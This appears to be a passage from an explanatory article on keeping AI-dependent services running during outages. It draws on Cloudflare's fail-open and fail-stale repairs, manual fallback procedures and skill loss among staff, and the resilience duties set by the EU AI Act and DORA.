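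Labels can go missing, like numbers. DNSFilter's *Domain Categorization & System Load* describes a fault in which well-known sites such as msn.com lost their category labels, and the company's web filter treated them as uncategorised. Uncategorised sites are normally ones that nobody has classified yet, so a customer who blocks them as a precaution could have blocked msn.com.

In its first repair plan, in December 2025, Cloudflare proposed that if the bot check failed again, traffic should pass with a "passable classification". This did not fully avoid the problem, because a request that nothing had classified would still get an ordinary value. Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025) quotes a better version, in which traffic passes without a score and some services let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. That choice is useful because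 a news site and a bank's login page need different defaults.

Cloudflare finished this work in 2026 and now prefers to "fail stale", meaning it continues with the last configuration that worked. Its engineers have decided for each service whether it should fail open or closed when no such configuration is available, and bot detection fails open. An old bot-detection file works nearly as well as a new one for a few hours, but it becomes less effective as bot makers change their methods, so a stale configuration needs an expiry date.

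### Offering less

Saved answers suit questions whose answers rarely change. The insurer's chatbot can reuse last week's answer to "Which documents do I need?" but not to "Have you paid me?". It should match questions strictly, because an answer about hail damage under one policy may be wrong under another, and it should show the answer's date. A system can reuse logins in the same way. During the November outage, a Cloudflare product that controls access to companies' internal tools refused most new logins and let in nobody unverified, but people who had already logged in could continue because their earlier check remained valid for a while.

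A read-only mode keeps information available but blocks changes. An agent in this mode can look up a policy and draft a letter but cannot send money. The operator should enforce this limit by revoking the agent's payment credentials, because the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt.

Some services can keep running after losing one source of information. Cloudflare's email filter lost access to a list of suspicious addresses that day and detected spam less accurately, but it kept delivering mail.

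Queues suit work that can wait. The system accepts each claim, gives the customer a reference number and decides later. If the insurer receives 1,000 claims an hour and its model is down for three hours, 3,000 claims will be waiting. With a quarter more capacity than it normally needs, the insurer can clear 250 of them an hour while handling new claims, so it takes 12 working hours to catch up. The insurer should also limit how fast users return once the service is restored. After Cloudflare repaired its bot-detection file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its dashboard for another 50 minutes.

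### Manual procedures and lost skills

When the software can't produce any output, people have to do the work. The insurer's 16 reviewers can decide 320 claims an hour, so about two thirds of new claims would have to wait. The insurer therefore needs a rule for which claims go first. It might start with customers who can't drive safely until their windscreen is repaired.

Manual work often depends on the same computers as the automated system. Reviewers need the policy, the customer's phone number and a way to pay, and a fault in the login system could cut them off from all three. Cloudflare's security tools blocked some of its engineers from reaching the systems they needed to repair. The company has since built backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised its emergency procedures.

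People also lose skills they do not use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this with AI at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced it to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign doctors at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

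Some skills last better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Claims reviewers might remember how to fill in the forms but become worse at noticing which facts matter. New reviewers, who have never worked without the model, may never have learned to notice them.

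Regular practice doesn't take much time. Deciding 20 ordinary claims a week without any AI output would take each of the insurer's reviewers an hour, or about 2% of a 50-hour week. The claims should include easy ones, which reviewers normally never see but would have to decide quickly in an outage. The insurer could check a sample of these decisions to see whether accuracy or speed was falling, and use the results to estimate how many claims it could handle by hand.

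### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers both stopping a system and keeping it running, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, the people who oversee a system must be able to notice faults, override its outputs and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Its developer may achieve this with technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

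The word "may" makes a backup optional under the Act, and Article 15 sets no minimum availability. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's introduction reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely. This suits a claims system better than a hospital alarm, which fails if it stops.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

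The four cases fall under different rules. The hospital alarm could be high-risk as a medical device or part of one, in which case the 2028 date applies. Driverless cars fall mostly under separate vehicle laws, to which corresponding requirements are due to be added. Annex III's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and a general chatbot is not high-risk unless someone intends it for a listed use. The insurer's windscreen system is probably not high-risk either, because the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

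An insurer in the EU has stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most banks, insurers and payment companies since 17 January 2025. These companies must have plans for continuing and recovering after a computer failure, and all but the smallest must test them at least once a year, including the switch from main systems to backups. If an outside supplier's service supports a critical or important function, the company must also have a plan for leaving that supplier, and it remains responsible for meeting its legal obligations. DORA does not mention confidence scores or language models, but a language model rented from an AI company could well count as such a service. DORA leaves the choice between failing open and failing closed to the company, and a plan for changing suppliers over six months would not help during an outage that lasts an afternoon.
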